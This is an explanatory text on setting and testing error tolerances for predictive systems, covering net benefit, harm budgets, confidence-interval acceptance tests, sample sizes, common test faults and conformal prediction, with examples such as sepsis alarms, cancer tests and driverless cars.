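Net benefit is a way of adding up found cases and needless actions on one scale. Let B be the benefit of acting on a person who has the condition, which is also the harm of missing that person. Let H be the harm of acting on someone who does not have it. Compared with acting on no one, a system gains B for each true positive and loses H for each false positive. Dividing the total by B expresses it in found cases, and dividing by the number of people, N, gives the result per person:

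net benefit = true positives / N − (false positives / N) × (H / B)

If one missed case is as bad as 19 needless actions, then H/B is 1/19, where H is the harm of a needless action and B is the benefit of acting on a real case. People often find it easier to say at what risk they would act than to state this ratio. Acting on someone whose probability of having the condition is q brings an expected gain of q × B and an expected loss of (1 − q) × H. These are equal when q / (1 − q) = H/B, so a ratio of 1/19 corresponds to a probability of 5%. Someone who would act at a 5% risk, but not below it, therefore considers one missed case as bad as 19 needless actions. For a well-calibrated model, 5% is also the best operating threshold.

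To turn this into a tolerance, write p for the prevalence, the share of people who have the condition. True positives per person are then sensitivity × p, and false positives per person are (1 − specificity) × (1 − p). Acting on no one has a net benefit of zero, so a system is worth using only if

sensitivity × p > (1 − specificity) × (1 − p) × (H / B)

Suppose 2% of people have the condition and the system's sensitivity is 90%. The left side of the inequality is then 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.018, so 1 − specificity must be less than 0.018 × 19 / 0.98, or about 0.349. Specificity must therefore exceed about 65%.

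Counting people gives the same result. Of 1,000 people, 20 have the condition and the system finds 18. Each case found offsets 19 needless actions, so 18 cases offset 18 × 19 = 342. The system must therefore act needlessly on fewer than 342 of the 980 people without the condition, or about 35% of them.

Acting on no one is only one of the simple policies that a system has to beat. Acting on everyone finds every case and has a net benefit of p − (1 − p) × (H / B). At 2% prevalence that is 0.02 − 0.98/19, or about −0.03, which is worse than doing nothing. At 10% prevalence it is 0.10 − 0.90/19, or about 0.05, so acting on everyone becomes the policy to beat. The system's net benefit exceeds it when

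specificity × (1 − p) × (H / B) > (1 − sensitivity) × p

If 10% of people have the condition and a miss is as bad as 19 needless actions, a system with 90% sensitivity is better than acting on everyone only if its specificity exceeds 0.10 × 0.10 × 19 / 0.90, or about 21%. Of 1,000 people, 100 have the condition and the system misses 10 of them. Those 10 misses are as bad as 190 needless actions, so the system must avoid more than 190 needless actions among the 900 people without the condition.

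*Detection of MCM5 as a novel non-invasive aid*, a study of a urine test for gynaecological cancers, uses a formula equivalent to comparing the test with acting on no one. Used alone, this formula can mislead. At 10% prevalence, a system with 90% sensitivity and zero specificity would pass, even though acting on everyone would be better.

The minimum depends on prevalence in a way that is hard to guess. These figures keep sensitivity at 90% and the ratio at 19:

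| Prevalence | Policy to beat | Specificity must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Act on no one | 83% |
| 2% | Act on no one | 65% |
| 5% | Either | 10% |
| 10% | Act on everyone | 21% |
| 30% | Act on everyone | 81% |

The required specificity is lowest at a prevalence of 5%. This is the risk at which acting and not acting are equally good, so acting for everyone does as well as acting for no one. Above a prevalence of about 34%, no specificity is high enough, and the system would need a higher sensitivity. The dependence on prevalence also complicates setting limits for separate groups. If 2% of one group and 10% of another have the condition, the same specificity could be too low for the first group and more than enough for the second.

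Requirements based on real data can differ just as much. *Clinical Utility of Multicancer Detection in Symptomatic Patients* (Cruz and Korthauer, 2025) examined Galleri, a blood test that uses machine learning to detect many types of cancer. The patients were British adults whom general practitioners had referred for urgent cancer investigation. A national guideline recommends referral at a 3% risk of cancer, which implies that missing one cancer is as bad as making about 32 unnecessary referrals.

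About 30% of patients referred for suspected lung cancer had cancer. Even if the test gave no false positives, it would need more than 92.8% sensitivity to be better than referring everyone. Among 1,000 such patients, sparing the 700 without cancer a referral would justify missing at most 21 of the 300 cancers.

Only 3.7% of patients referred for suspected gynaecological cancer had cancer, and Galleri detected just 49% of those cancers. Cruz and Korthauer still estimate that using the test would be equivalent to avoiding about 33,000 unnecessary referrals per 100,000 patients, with a plausible range from about 8,000 to 54,000. Per 100,000 patients, the test would spare more than 92,000 an unnecessary referral but miss nearly 1,900 cancers, which at the guideline's rate are as bad as about 61,000 unnecessary referrals.

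Many people would hesitate to use a test that misses half the cancers, and the researchers who ran the original study concluded that the test needed further optimisation. The calculation is only as reliable as the 3% figure, which came from a guideline on whom to refer. The people who agreed on that figure may not have been considering a test that would send half the cancer patients home.

A limit derived from the consequences of errors is also a break-even point. In the example with 2% prevalence, a system with 66% specificity would pass, but its net benefit would equal finding only about 5 cases per 10,000 people, before counting the cost of software and staff training. The organisation should therefore set its limit some way above break-even.

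The calculation can fail for several reasons. Sandberg and colleagues say this approach is useful only where the links from test to decision to health outcome are straightforward and strong. A sepsis score that doctors consult along with a dozen other signs may have no clear effect of its own. Net benefit also assumes that every false alarm does the same harm, although the hundredth in a week may lead nurses to ignore the next real one. In some cases, it is best to use no system at all. Assel and Vickers describe a test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity for a cancer that affects 0.1% of patients. Among 10,000 patients, it would find 8 cancers and cause 999 needless biopsies, or about 125 for each cancer found. The doctors in the example would accept no more than 19.

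### The method being replaced

Measuring how well the current method performs is often easier than putting a value on harms. If nurses already screen for sepsis, the hospital can run the alarm on the same patients and require it to do at least as well as the nurses.

Comparing the software with the nurses still requires deciding which errors count. Suppose the nurses find 35 of the 50 cases and raise 60 false alarms, while the software finds 40 and raises 95. The software has better sensitivity but worse specificity, so it would fail a rule requiring it to match the nurses on both. But it finds 5 more cases with 35 more false alarms, or 7 extra false alarms per extra case. A hospital that would accept 19 false alarms per extra case should regard the software as an improvement.

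Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ask whether an AI system should be compared with an average human or the best one. The answer should depend on whom the system will replace. The average nurse is a fair comparison for an alarm that will take over from whichever nurse is on duty. But if every difficult case now goes to a specialist and the software will end that practice, the average would be too lenient.

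An organisation may accept slightly worse performance in return for another advantage, such as faster results. The non-inferiority margin is how much worse the new method is allowed to be. Small losses can add up over repeated updates. If each version may be 2 percentage points less sensitive than the one before, sensitivity could fall by 10 points over five updates without any version failing. The organisation can prevent this by comparing every version with the original method, or by setting a fixed minimum for performance.

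In *CORE-MD clinical risk score for regulatory evaluation*, Rademakers, Biasin and colleagues, a group of European clinicians, engineers and regulators, say that a new medical AI tool must improve the balance of benefit and risk compared with the state of the art, while keeping the absolute risk as low as possible. The second condition matters when the present method is poor. If nurses find only 40% of sepsis cases, an alarm that finds 41% does better but may still leave too many patients untreated.

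This way of setting a limit cannot be used when nobody has measured the present method or when the system does something new. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues observe that for a new procedure, the organisation has to ask directly what harm the system could do and whether that harm is acceptable.

### The best performance now achievable

It is usually easy to set the limit at what good products already achieve, because data on current performance are easy to find. Jones and colleagues describe two ways to do this. A laboratory body can take the best routinely available method as its standard, which pushes all laboratories to improve, or it can choose a level that, for example, 80% of laboratories already reach, which pushes only the weakest to improve.

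Like the AI Act's "state of the art", neither version accounts for what patients need. Some patients with too much sodium in their blood must have it lowered slowly, by no more than about 0.3% an hour, because a faster fall can make the brain swell. Jones and colleagues note that current sodium tests have a typical random error of 0.5%, so even the best laboratory couldn't reliably detect an hour's change.

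Hospitals deal with this by testing every six hours, by which time the permitted change is large enough to measure. Designers of a predictive system can likewise choose a use for which the system is accurate enough. If the best available model can't predict tomorrow's river level closely enough to decide whether to evacuate, the town could use it only to decide when to send people to watch the wall, which requires less accuracy. The town should not loosen the limit for evacuation merely because no product meets it.

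Jones and colleagues also separate a requirement, which current methods must meet, from an aspiration, which may be out of reach for now. A tolerance is a requirement, so even the best system in its field can fail it. The best achievable performance can still help check a limit set by other means. If an organisation sets a minimum of 65% specificity based on the consequences of errors, and several products reach 90%, it has little reason to accept 66%.

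### A budget of tolerable harm

Where an error can kill, an organisation may prefer to start from how often it could tolerate the harm and work backwards to an error rate. Suppose a chemical company uses a model to warn of dangerous pressure rises in its reactors, which happen 100 times a year. If the model misses one, an operator watching the gauges serves as the backup and fails to act in time in 10% of cases. The company decides that it will tolerate at most 0.1 harmful misses a year, or one in ten years on average. The calculation is

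dangerous events a year × miss rate × backup failure rate ≤ harmful misses allowed a year

100 × miss rate × 0.10 ≤ 0.1

so the model may miss at most 1% of the events, which means a sensitivity of at least 99%. Without the backup, the limit would be 0.1%.

The calculation multiplies the two failure rates, which is correct only if the operator is no more likely to fail when the model has failed. That assumption is often wrong, because the same events can be hard for both to detect. Both might miss a slow, irregular rise in pressure, or a faulty sensor could give both the wrong reading.

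The company needs to know how often the operator fails on the events the model misses. If the operator fails in 10% of all events but in half of those the model misses, the model may miss only 0.2% of events. If the operator fails whenever the model does, the limit falls to 0.1% and the backup adds nothing. A company that kept the 1% limit in that case would have one harmful miss a year instead of one every ten years.

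To test the assumption, the company can have the model and the operator judge the same events separately and count how often both fail. Suppose the model misses 10 of 1,000 recorded events and the operator misses 100. If the failures were independent, the two would share about 1 miss. If they share 5, the operator's failure rate among the model's misses is 50%.

A single joint miss would be encouraging but weak evidence, because 1 failure in 10 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 39% at 95% confidence. The company could get better evidence by collecting many more events of the kinds the model misses and replaying them to operators. Until then, it would be prudent to assume a backup failure rate well above 10%.

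Introducing the model can weaken the backup, because operators who see few missed warnings may watch the gauges less closely. A failure rate measured before installation could then be too low. Rademakers and colleagues note that human oversight may also be less effective among less experienced users, who might benefit most from such tools. The company should therefore measure operators' performance with the model running, in drills where its warnings are deliberately withheld, and include newly trained staff.

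Staying within a harm budget depends on the number of events as much as on the error rate. *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes*, which draws on tuberculosis testing, makes the same point about disease. At any given sensitivity and specificity, the number of people missed or treated needlessly depends on prevalence. If the company doubles its reactors and has 200 dangerous events a year, the allowed miss rate halves to 0.5%. The budget should cover the whole company, because twenty sites with a limit of 0.1 harmful misses a year each could together have two.

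This approach fails when nobody can estimate how often the dangerous event occurs, or when the allowed miss rate is too low to verify. Confirming even a 1% limit with 95% confidence takes about 300 events without a miss, which is three years' worth for this company. The company also needs a separate limit on false alarms, because a model that sounded the alarm continuously would never miss an event and so would stay within the budget. Someone must also justify the figure of 0.1. If a cheap second sensor would cut the harm to 0.01, the company should not reject it just because the harm is already within the budget.

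### Whose valuation of harm counts

A missed case of sepsis harms the patient, nurses bear much of the burden of false alarms, and the hospital pays for both. Judgments about how bad each type of error is should therefore come mainly from the people who would suffer the errors and those who would have to respond to them, and a named body should make the final decision.

The form of the question affects how useful doctors' answers are. Jones and colleagues cite a study in which doctors often treated a change in a diabetes test as medically significant when it was within the test's error, so doctors may not be reliable judges of how accurate a test has to be. They are better able to say how many needless biopsies they would accept to find one cancer. Assel and Vickers argue that anyone who can't answer such a question can't use a predicted risk to make the decision either.

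Doctors can honestly disagree about how likely a disease must be to justify treatment. Van Calster and colleagues report that doctors in different countries gave answers from 5% to 40% when asked at what probability of cancer they would choose advanced surgery for an ovarian tumour. A doctor who chooses 5% accepts 19 needless operations for each needed one, compared with 1.5 at 40%. Some of the difference may reflect circumstances. Assel and Vickers point out that a healthy young patient worried about cancer may reasonably want a biopsy at a lower risk than an older patient with other illnesses.

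It is worth checking whether such a disagreement affects the decision before trying to settle it. In the example with 2% prevalence and 90% sensitivity, people who consider a missed case as bad as 19 needless actions need a specificity above 65%, and people who consider it as bad as 9 need one above 83%. If the system's specificity is 90%, both groups should accept it. Van Calster and colleagues found this kind of agreement for ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model. Using it had a higher net benefit than extensive surgery for everyone or for no one at every threshold from 5% to 40%.

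An organisation can set a tolerance that requires the system to beat both acting on everyone and acting on no one, across the whole agreed range of weightings between misses and needless actions. Which end of the range is stricter depends on prevalence. The people most concerned about needless actions demand the higher specificity when prevalence is 2%, but at 10% the people most concerned about misses do, because they would otherwise act on everyone.

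The Brier score, a standard measure for predicted probabilities, has been criticized for averaging over valuations that no doctor would hold as well as plausible ones. Flores and colleagues propose averaging a system's losses over only the plausible range. This average is a good way to choose between systems that have already met the tolerance. It is risky as the tolerance itself, because a system could do well on average and still be worse than doing nothing for people whose valuations are at one end of the range.

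If the system passes at one end of the range of valuations and fails at the other, calculation can't settle whether it should pass. Where each patient decides separately, the organisation can allow different operating thresholds and use the system only for patients whose preferences it suits. A flood siren sounds for the whole town, so before the test the responsible authority has to choose one valuation, publish it and record the objections.

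Some people reject weighing one kind of error against another. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that assuming any ratio between a patient's death and a health service's efficiency already takes a contested ethical position. Separate limits let an organisation avoid stating such a ratio, but its decisions will still imply one. If a hospital keeps its 85% specificity limit and so refuses the setting that finds 5 more sepsis cases for 95 more false alarms, it has decided that finding one more case is not worth 19 more false alarms. The people who set the limit should see that figure before they approve the limit.

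## Testing whether a system meets its tolerance

Once a hospital has approved its limits, it needs a test that the system can fail. Suppose it wants a new sepsis alarm to have at least 85% sensitivity. The test plan has six steps, and their order matters because each step settles a choice that people could otherwise change after seeing the results.

1. Fix the acceptance criterion. The hospital writes the tolerance as a pass-or-fail rule, for example: "The lower end of the exact 95% interval for sensitivity must be at least 85%."
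2. Calculate the sample size. A statistician works out how many sepsis cases the test needs for a good alarm to have a good chance of passing.
3. Seal the test data. Someone outside the development team collects the cases, has physicians settle the diagnoses and locks the file. Nobody may use it to train the model or to choose between versions.
4. Fix the operating threshold. The developer chooses it on other data and records it with the software's version number.
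5. Run the test once. The tester puts every case through that version and counts them all, including those for which the software crashes or gives no score.
6. Compare the confidence bound with the limit. The alarm passes or fails, and the hospital does what its tolerance prescribes.

The plan should also specify what would justify a second run. A disappointing score would not be a valid reason, though a corrupted file might be. Specificity needs to be tested the same way, but it is usually easier to measure because patients without sepsis are much more common.

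### Why 92 of 100 can fail and 184 of 200 can pass

Suppose the alarm detects 92 of 100 cases. The exact 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from 84.8% to 96.5%. The alarm fails because the lower end of that interval is below the 85% limit, even though its score of 92% is above it.

"Exact" means that the interval is calculated directly from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of detections when every case has the same chance of being detected. The lower end is the sensitivity at which 92 or more detections would occur by chance in 2.5% of tests. An alarm with a true sensitivity of exactly 85% would reach 92 in about 2.75% of tests. This is slightly above 2.5%, so the hospital can't rule out a sensitivity of 85%, and would have needed 93 detections to do so.

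Suppose the alarm detects 184 of 200 cases. The score is still 92%, but the lower end of the interval is now about 87.3%, so the alarm passes. Luck matters less in a larger test. An alarm with 85% sensitivity would detect at least 92 of 100 cases in about 1 in 36 tests, but at least 184 of 200 in only about 1 in 470.

The criterion has to specify the type of interval as well as the confidence level. Otherwise, a supplier could turn a failure into a pass by choosing the formula after the test. The hospital judged its first alarm, which found 40 of 50 cases, by a one-sided 95% bound. That bound allows a 5% chance of a lucky score, while the lower end of a two-sided 95% interval allows only 2.5%. The new alarm, which found 92 of 100 cases, failed, but it would pass under the one-sided rule, which gives a bound of about 86%. It would also pass under a common textbook approximation, which puts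 the lower end of the two-sided interval at 86.7%.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ask how much of the plausible range should lie above the acceptance limit. In safety-critical use, the whole range should lie above it, apart from the small chance of error that the criterion allows. If the hospital only required the range to include 85%, the easiest way to pass would be to run a very small test. An alarm that found 6 of 10 cases would pass, because its range runs from 26% to 88%.

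An alarm can fail the test even if it meets the limit. This one detected 92 of 100 cases, so its true sensitivity could well be 90% or more. The hospital may plan a larger test with new cases, but in the meantime it doesn't have adequate evidence for using the alarm.

### How many cases to collect

The number of cases depends on how good the alarm really is, which nobody knows before the test. The statistician therefore assumes a likely value, based on earlier data, and calculates the chance that such an alarm would pass. For the 85% limit and the exact two-sided 95% interval, the chances are:

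| Sepsis cases | Detections needed | Chance of passing if true sensitivity is 90% | If it is 92% | If it is 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 48 | 11% | 23% | 54% |
| 100 | 93 | 21% | 45% | 87% |
| 200 | 181 | 47% | 82% | over 99% |
| 300 | 268 | 69% | 96% | over 99% |
| 400 | 355 | 82% | 99% | over 99% |

With 100 sepsis cases, an alarm that truly detects 92% of sepsis is more likely to fail the test than to pass it. A hospital that wants such an alarm to have at least an 80% chance of passing needs about 200 cases. If 5% of its patients develop sepsis, it will have to follow about 4,000 patients to find that many.

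An approximate formula gives a starting point. Let L be the limit and S the sensitivity that the statistician expects. For an 80% chance of passing,

cases needed ≈ [(1.96 × √(L × (1 − L)) + 0.84 × √(S × (1 − S))) / (S − L)]²

With L = 0.85 and S = 0.92, the formula gives about 176 cases, which the statistician should check with the exact calculation. For a 90% chance, 1.28 replaces 0.84. The gap between S and L has the largest effect, so a system that barely meets its limit needs many more test cases. If the expected sensitivity is only 88%, the formula gives about 1,050.

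Planners often forget that a system that meets its tolerance can still fail a test by chance. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report on self-driving cars, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far cars with a fatality rate 20% below that of human drivers would have to travel to demonstrate the difference. About 5 billion miles would be enough if the cars had exactly the expected number of fatal accidents, but a test of that length has only a 50% chance of succeeding. An 80% chance requires more than 11 billion miles.

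The expected sensitivity should be a cautious estimate, since models often do worse in a new hospital than in the one where the developer built them. If the alarm must also pass on specificity, its chance of passing both tests is lower. For example, an alarm with an 82% chance of passing on sensitivity and a 90% chance of passing on specificity has about a 74% chance of passing both, if the two results are independent.

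### Showing that a system is no worse than the present method

If the tolerance includes a non-inferiority margin, the hospital needs a non-inferiority test to check whether the new method could plausibly be worse than the current one by more than that margin. The tester calculates an interval for the difference between the two methods, and the new method passes if the whole interval lies on the acceptable side of the margin.

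Suppose the hospital will accept a loss of less than 5 percentage points in sensitivity. Nurses and the alarm screen the same patients, of whom 200 have sepsis. Both find the same 150 cases, the nurses alone find another 20, the alarm alone finds another 18, and both miss 12. The nurses therefore find 85% of the cases and the alarm finds 84%.

Only the 38 cases on which the alarm and the nurses disagree carry information about the difference in their sensitivity. The 95% interval for the alarm's sensitivity minus the nurses' runs from about −7 to +5 points. The alarm fails because it could be about 7 points worse than the nurses, which is outside the margin. The difference is not statistically significant, since the interval includes zero, but a supplier would be wrong to conclude from this that the alarm performs as well as the nurses.

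"No significant difference" means only that the test did not detect a difference, and a small test can easily miss a large one. If nurses found 17 of 20 cases and an alarm found 14, the difference would be 15 percentage points, but it could easily fall short of significance, for example if the nurses alone found 5 cases and the alarm alone found 2. If a supplier could pass by showing no significant difference, it would do best to test on as few patients as possible. In a non-inferiority test, a larger study gives an alarm that is within tolerance a better chance of passing. With 800 cases in the same proportions as the 200, the interval would run from about −4 to +2 points and the alarm would pass.

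A very large test can also show that a method is non-inferior and yet definitely worse, for example if the interval runs from −4 to −1. The margin permits such a loss, so when the hospital sets the margin, it should make sure it would accept that result.

Careless work makes it easier to pass a non-inferiority test. If physicians label some patients without sepsis as cases, both methods will seem to miss those patients, and a real difference between the methods will look smaller. The same mistakes would make an ordinary superiority test harder to pass.

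Kalra and Paddock mention that a non-inferiority test might reduce the driving needed if society expected self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers but would accept slightly less safe ones. By their formula, if the cars were actually 20% safer and the rule allowed them to be up to 10% more dangerous, the driving required would fall from 11 billion miles to about 5 billion.

### Failures too rare to count

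Some limits are so low that a system which meets them may show no failures during the whole test. If each trial fails with probability p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

If a system has no failures in n independent trials, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. This is why the chemical company with a 1% limit on missed events needed about 300 events without a miss. A limit of 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 37,000 if the criterion uses a two-sided 95% interval.

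A good system can also fail this test. One with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000, ten times better than the limit requires, still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 30,000 trials. The plan can instead permit at most one failure in about 47,400 trials, which such a system would pass 92% of the time. The team has to choose between the two rules before testing starts.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes how ISO 21448, a standard for the safety of automated driving, uses the same zero-failure formula to set a test distance. If the car behaves dangerously before covering that distance, the engineers must start a new test rather than extend the old one, and they must first change the system if the behaviour was serious enough. Suppose a team plans 30,000 clean trials, sees one failure and then decides to continue to 47,400. A system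 exactly at the limit would then have about a 7.6% chance of passing, although the team would still report 95% confidence, which implies a chance of at most 5%.

#### Why testing alone is not enough

Aviation engineers have long worked with much lower limits. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The average time to failure is then about 10 billion hours, which is more than a million years of testing with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

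The two NASA researchers then examined two shortcuts. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the falling failure rate. They fitted such a trend to data from six programs. Based on the trend, finding the last bug that had to be fixed to reach the required reliability would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing, depending on the program.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the software and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions will almost never fail together. At one run per second, the chance of a system failure in an hour would be about 1 in 100 million. Without independence, it could be as high as about 1 in 100. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence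 would predict. Testing whether joint failures are rare enough would take as long as testing the whole system. The same objection applies to combining several AI models, especially models trained on the same data.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process test inputs quickly. If the system in their example received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected testing time would be 1.3 years. Many medical predictions fit this description, since software can score thousands of stored records overnight. But testers also need the right answer for each record. For a sepsis alarm, finding enough patients with a reliable diagnosis takes far longer than running the software.

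Other specialists agree about the extremes but think some measurement is possible. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that only "relatively modest" levels of reliability can be claimed with scientific justification. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, shows that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, but thinks it unlikely to be practical in every case. He worries that standards will therefore omit quantification, and that engineers who merely follow them will miss chances to reduce risk.

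#### Self-driving cars as a test of the argument

Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure rule to driving. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. To have an 80% chance of showing a 5% improvement, the cars would have to drive 215 billion miles. The human death rate would also change during the test, as it had already fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994.

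More common events can be tested with far less driving. Showing an injury rate no higher than that of human drivers would take 3.9 million miles without an injury, or about two months for the same fleet. Later evidence has followed this pattern. Waymo, a driverless taxi service, reports about 220 million miles without a human driver up to March 2026, with 94% fewer crashes causing serious or worse injuries than its human benchmark. That is a reduction of 47 crashes, which implies about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 50. Even the upper confidence bound for 3 crashes, just under 8, is far below 50.

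The same mileage is too small to show that a fleet has a lower death rate than human drivers. At the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused between two and three deaths over that distance. Even if a fleet had driven it without a death, the upper bound on its death rate would be about 1.36 per 100 million miles, which is still above the human rate. Waymo also collected most of the mileage while carrying passengers, so it could not have used these figures to decide whether to carry its first passengers.

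*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out that outsiders can repeat such calculations only if operators publish their mileage. The paper instead compares the mix of crash types, so its method needs no mileage and covers every company that files crash reports in the United States, but it can't show how often crashes happen.

Kalra and Paddock recommend supplementing road tests with simulation, tests of specific scenarios and small pilot studies, though they expect some uncertainty to remain. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) describes the common practice of starting with a few vehicles and adding more if nothing unexpected happens. Starting small provides little evidence about rare failures, but it exposes fewer people to harm if the system is less safe than the developer expected. Simulation can produce thousands of dangerous situations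 in a day, but its results are only as accurate as its model of the road. If an organisation's failure limit is too low to verify, it should say which parts of its safety case rest on measured failures and which on engineering judgement.

### Faults in the test

All these calculations assume a fair test on independent, correctly labelled cases that resemble those in later use. Six faults are common, and they rarely show in the final score.

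#### Reused test data

If a developer repeatedly improves a system and retests it on the same cases, the best score may overstate its accuracy. Suppose ten versions all have a true sensitivity of 85% and make unrelated errors on the same 100 cases. By luck alone, the best of them will detect about 90 on average. Signs of this problem include a lower score on new cases and an access log with many earlier runs. Using a fresh set of sealed cases for each formal test prevents it. Scores can also be too high when the same patients' records appear in both the training and test data, which a search for duplicates can find.

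#### Repeated looks

Checking results as they arrive and stopping as soon as they look good also makes a system more likely to pass by luck. Under the two-sided 95% rule, an alarm exactly at the limit has at most a 2.5% chance of passing if the results are checked once, but roughly a 7% chance if they are checked at five equally spaced points. An arbitrary-looking number of cases that nobody planned, such as 137, is a warning sign. Teams that need an early answer can schedule the checks in advance and require stronger evidence at each one. With five checks, requiring a one-sided confidence of about 99.2% each time, instead of 97.5%, keeps the overall chance near 2.5%.

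#### Unrepresentative sites

A system can pass a test because most of the cases came from a site where it performs well. Suppose the 184 detections in 200 cases were 144 of 150 at a teaching hospital and 40 of 50 at a rural one. The overall score is 92%, but the rural hospital's is 80%, and a buyer with wards like the rural hospital's should not rely on the pass. Separate results for each site reveal the problem, provided the test included more than one kind of site. IMDRF's *Clinical Evidence for IVD Medical Devices* (2026), draft guidance on tests of blood and other samples, tells evaluators to check whether results agree across sites, look for the reason if they don't, and include all the data sets regardless.

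Sometimes a condition is missing from every site. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads the company has already mapped. The cars' record therefore provides little evidence of how they would perform on unmapped country roads, however many miles it covers.

#### Several records from one person

Two photographs of the same mole are not two independent cases, because software that misses the mole in one will probably miss it in the other. With m records per person and a correlation r between their results, the effective number of cases is

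total records / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Suppose a test set has 200 photographs of melanomas from 50 patients, four from each, and results for the same patient have a correlation of 0.5. The photographs then provide about as much information as 80 independent cases. With a score of 92%, the lower bound is about 84%, so software that seemed comfortably above the 85% limit fails the test. Having far fewer patients than records is a sign that treating the photographs as independent will cause this error.

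Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest keeping all of a patient's images in the same part of the data, so that the test measures performance on new patients. This makes it harder to balance image features, such as the type of camera, across the parts. They also describe bootstrapping, the usual way to estimate uncertainty in machine learning, in which a computer draws many new samples from the test set and measures how much the score varies. If patients have more than one image each, the computer should draw patients rather than images. Bootstrapping can't give a useful upper bound on the failure rate when the test had no failures, because every new sample will also have none and the estimated bound will be zero.

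#### Faulty reference standards

Errors in the reference standard can make a good system fail the test. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, but the physicians also wrongly label 10 of the others as having it. An alarm that finds all 50 real cases and raises no false alarms would appear to detect only 50 of 60, or 83%, and would fall below the 85% limit. Having two physicians judge the same charts separately gives some idea of how often such errors occur.

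The reference standard can also make the system look more accurate than it is. If physicians look closely only at patients for whom the alarm sounded, they will overlook many of the cases it missed. Suppose an alarm finds 40 of 50 cases and the physicians notice only 4 of the other 10. Its measured sensitivity is then 40 of 44, or 91%, instead of 80%. To check for this, an auditor can ask how many patients without an alarm had the full diagnostic check. Physicians should make their diagnoses without knowing whether the alarm sounded.

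AI can make the right answer harder to define. According to IMDRF, software may find patterns in tissue that trained experts can't recognise or verify. IMDRF suggests that evaluators may then put more weight on how well the output matches the patient's clinical condition.

#### Groups too small to judge

A system can't pass a demanding test on a small group, however well it performs. With an 85% limit and a two-sided 95% interval, even a perfect score passes only if the group has at least 23 cases. The hospital had only 10 sepsis patients on immune-suppressing drugs, so it could not have shown that the alarm worked for them. A finding of "no significant difference" between them and other patients would not have shown this either.

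Whether a group is large enough to test depends on how common the outcome is. Waymo (2026) reports significantly fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark over 5.4 million miles in Atlanta. But human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.2 crashes causing serious or fatal injuries over that distance. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have about a 30% chance of having none, so the absence of such crashes would be weak evidence that a fleet is safer.

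Readers can spot this fault from the number of events in each group, so a report should print that number beside every percentage. If a group has too few events, the tester should record its result as undecided. Under IMDRF's draft, manufacturers with insufficient evidence can collect more data or narrow the intended use, the same two options the hospital had for its patients on immune-suppressing drugs.

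## Adjusting a model's output to a chosen error rate

An organisation can choose an error rate and then adjust a finished model to meet it, whereas an acceptance test only passes or fails a system as it is. The organisation can widen the model's answers, so that a flood forecast gives a range of river levels instead of a single one. It can lower the alarm threshold, so that the system misses fewer real events. Or it can let the model abstain and pass difficult cases to a person.

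These adjustments do not require retraining the model or knowing how it works. They do require a calibration set, meaning cases with known outcomes that were not used to train the model. Despite its name, the set is used here to set an error rate, not to correct predicted probabilities. The adjusted model should still undergo an acceptance test on new cases, because the methods rest on an assumption that can be false.

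### Widening the answers

Split conformal prediction is the simplest of these methods. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, set out the procedure. For a town that wants its river-level forecasts to be wrong at most 10% of the time, it works like this:

1. Take a finished forecasting model and 99 past forecasts that played no part in its training.
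2. Work out the error of each forecast, which is the gap between the forecast and the measured level, ignoring direction.
3. Sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest.
4. Find the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 35 centimetres.
5. Give every new forecast as a range that extends 35 centimetres either side. A forecast of 4.20 metres becomes 3.85 to 4.55 metres.

With n errors ranked from smallest to largest and a tolerated error rate α, the rule takes the error with rank (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 100 × 0.9, or 90. The extra 1 counts the new forecast, whose error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among the 100. There is therefore a 90% chance that it is no larger than the 90th smallest of the old errors.

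Coverage is the share of true values that fall inside their ranges. The method guarantees at least 90% coverage on average for any model and any number of calibration cases, but the ranges are wide if the model is poor. If the calibration set is too small for the tolerance, the ranges become infinitely wide. For example, with 99 errors, a 1% tolerance uses the largest error, and a stricter tolerance would need a 100th.

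The guarantee assumes that the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that the 99 old forecasts and the new one were equally likely to come in any order. The assumption fails if the old forecasts come from a dry summer and the new one from a wet winter, or if a new dam has changed the river. Daily forecasts from a single flood are also a poor calibration set, because errors on neighbouring days tend to be alike.

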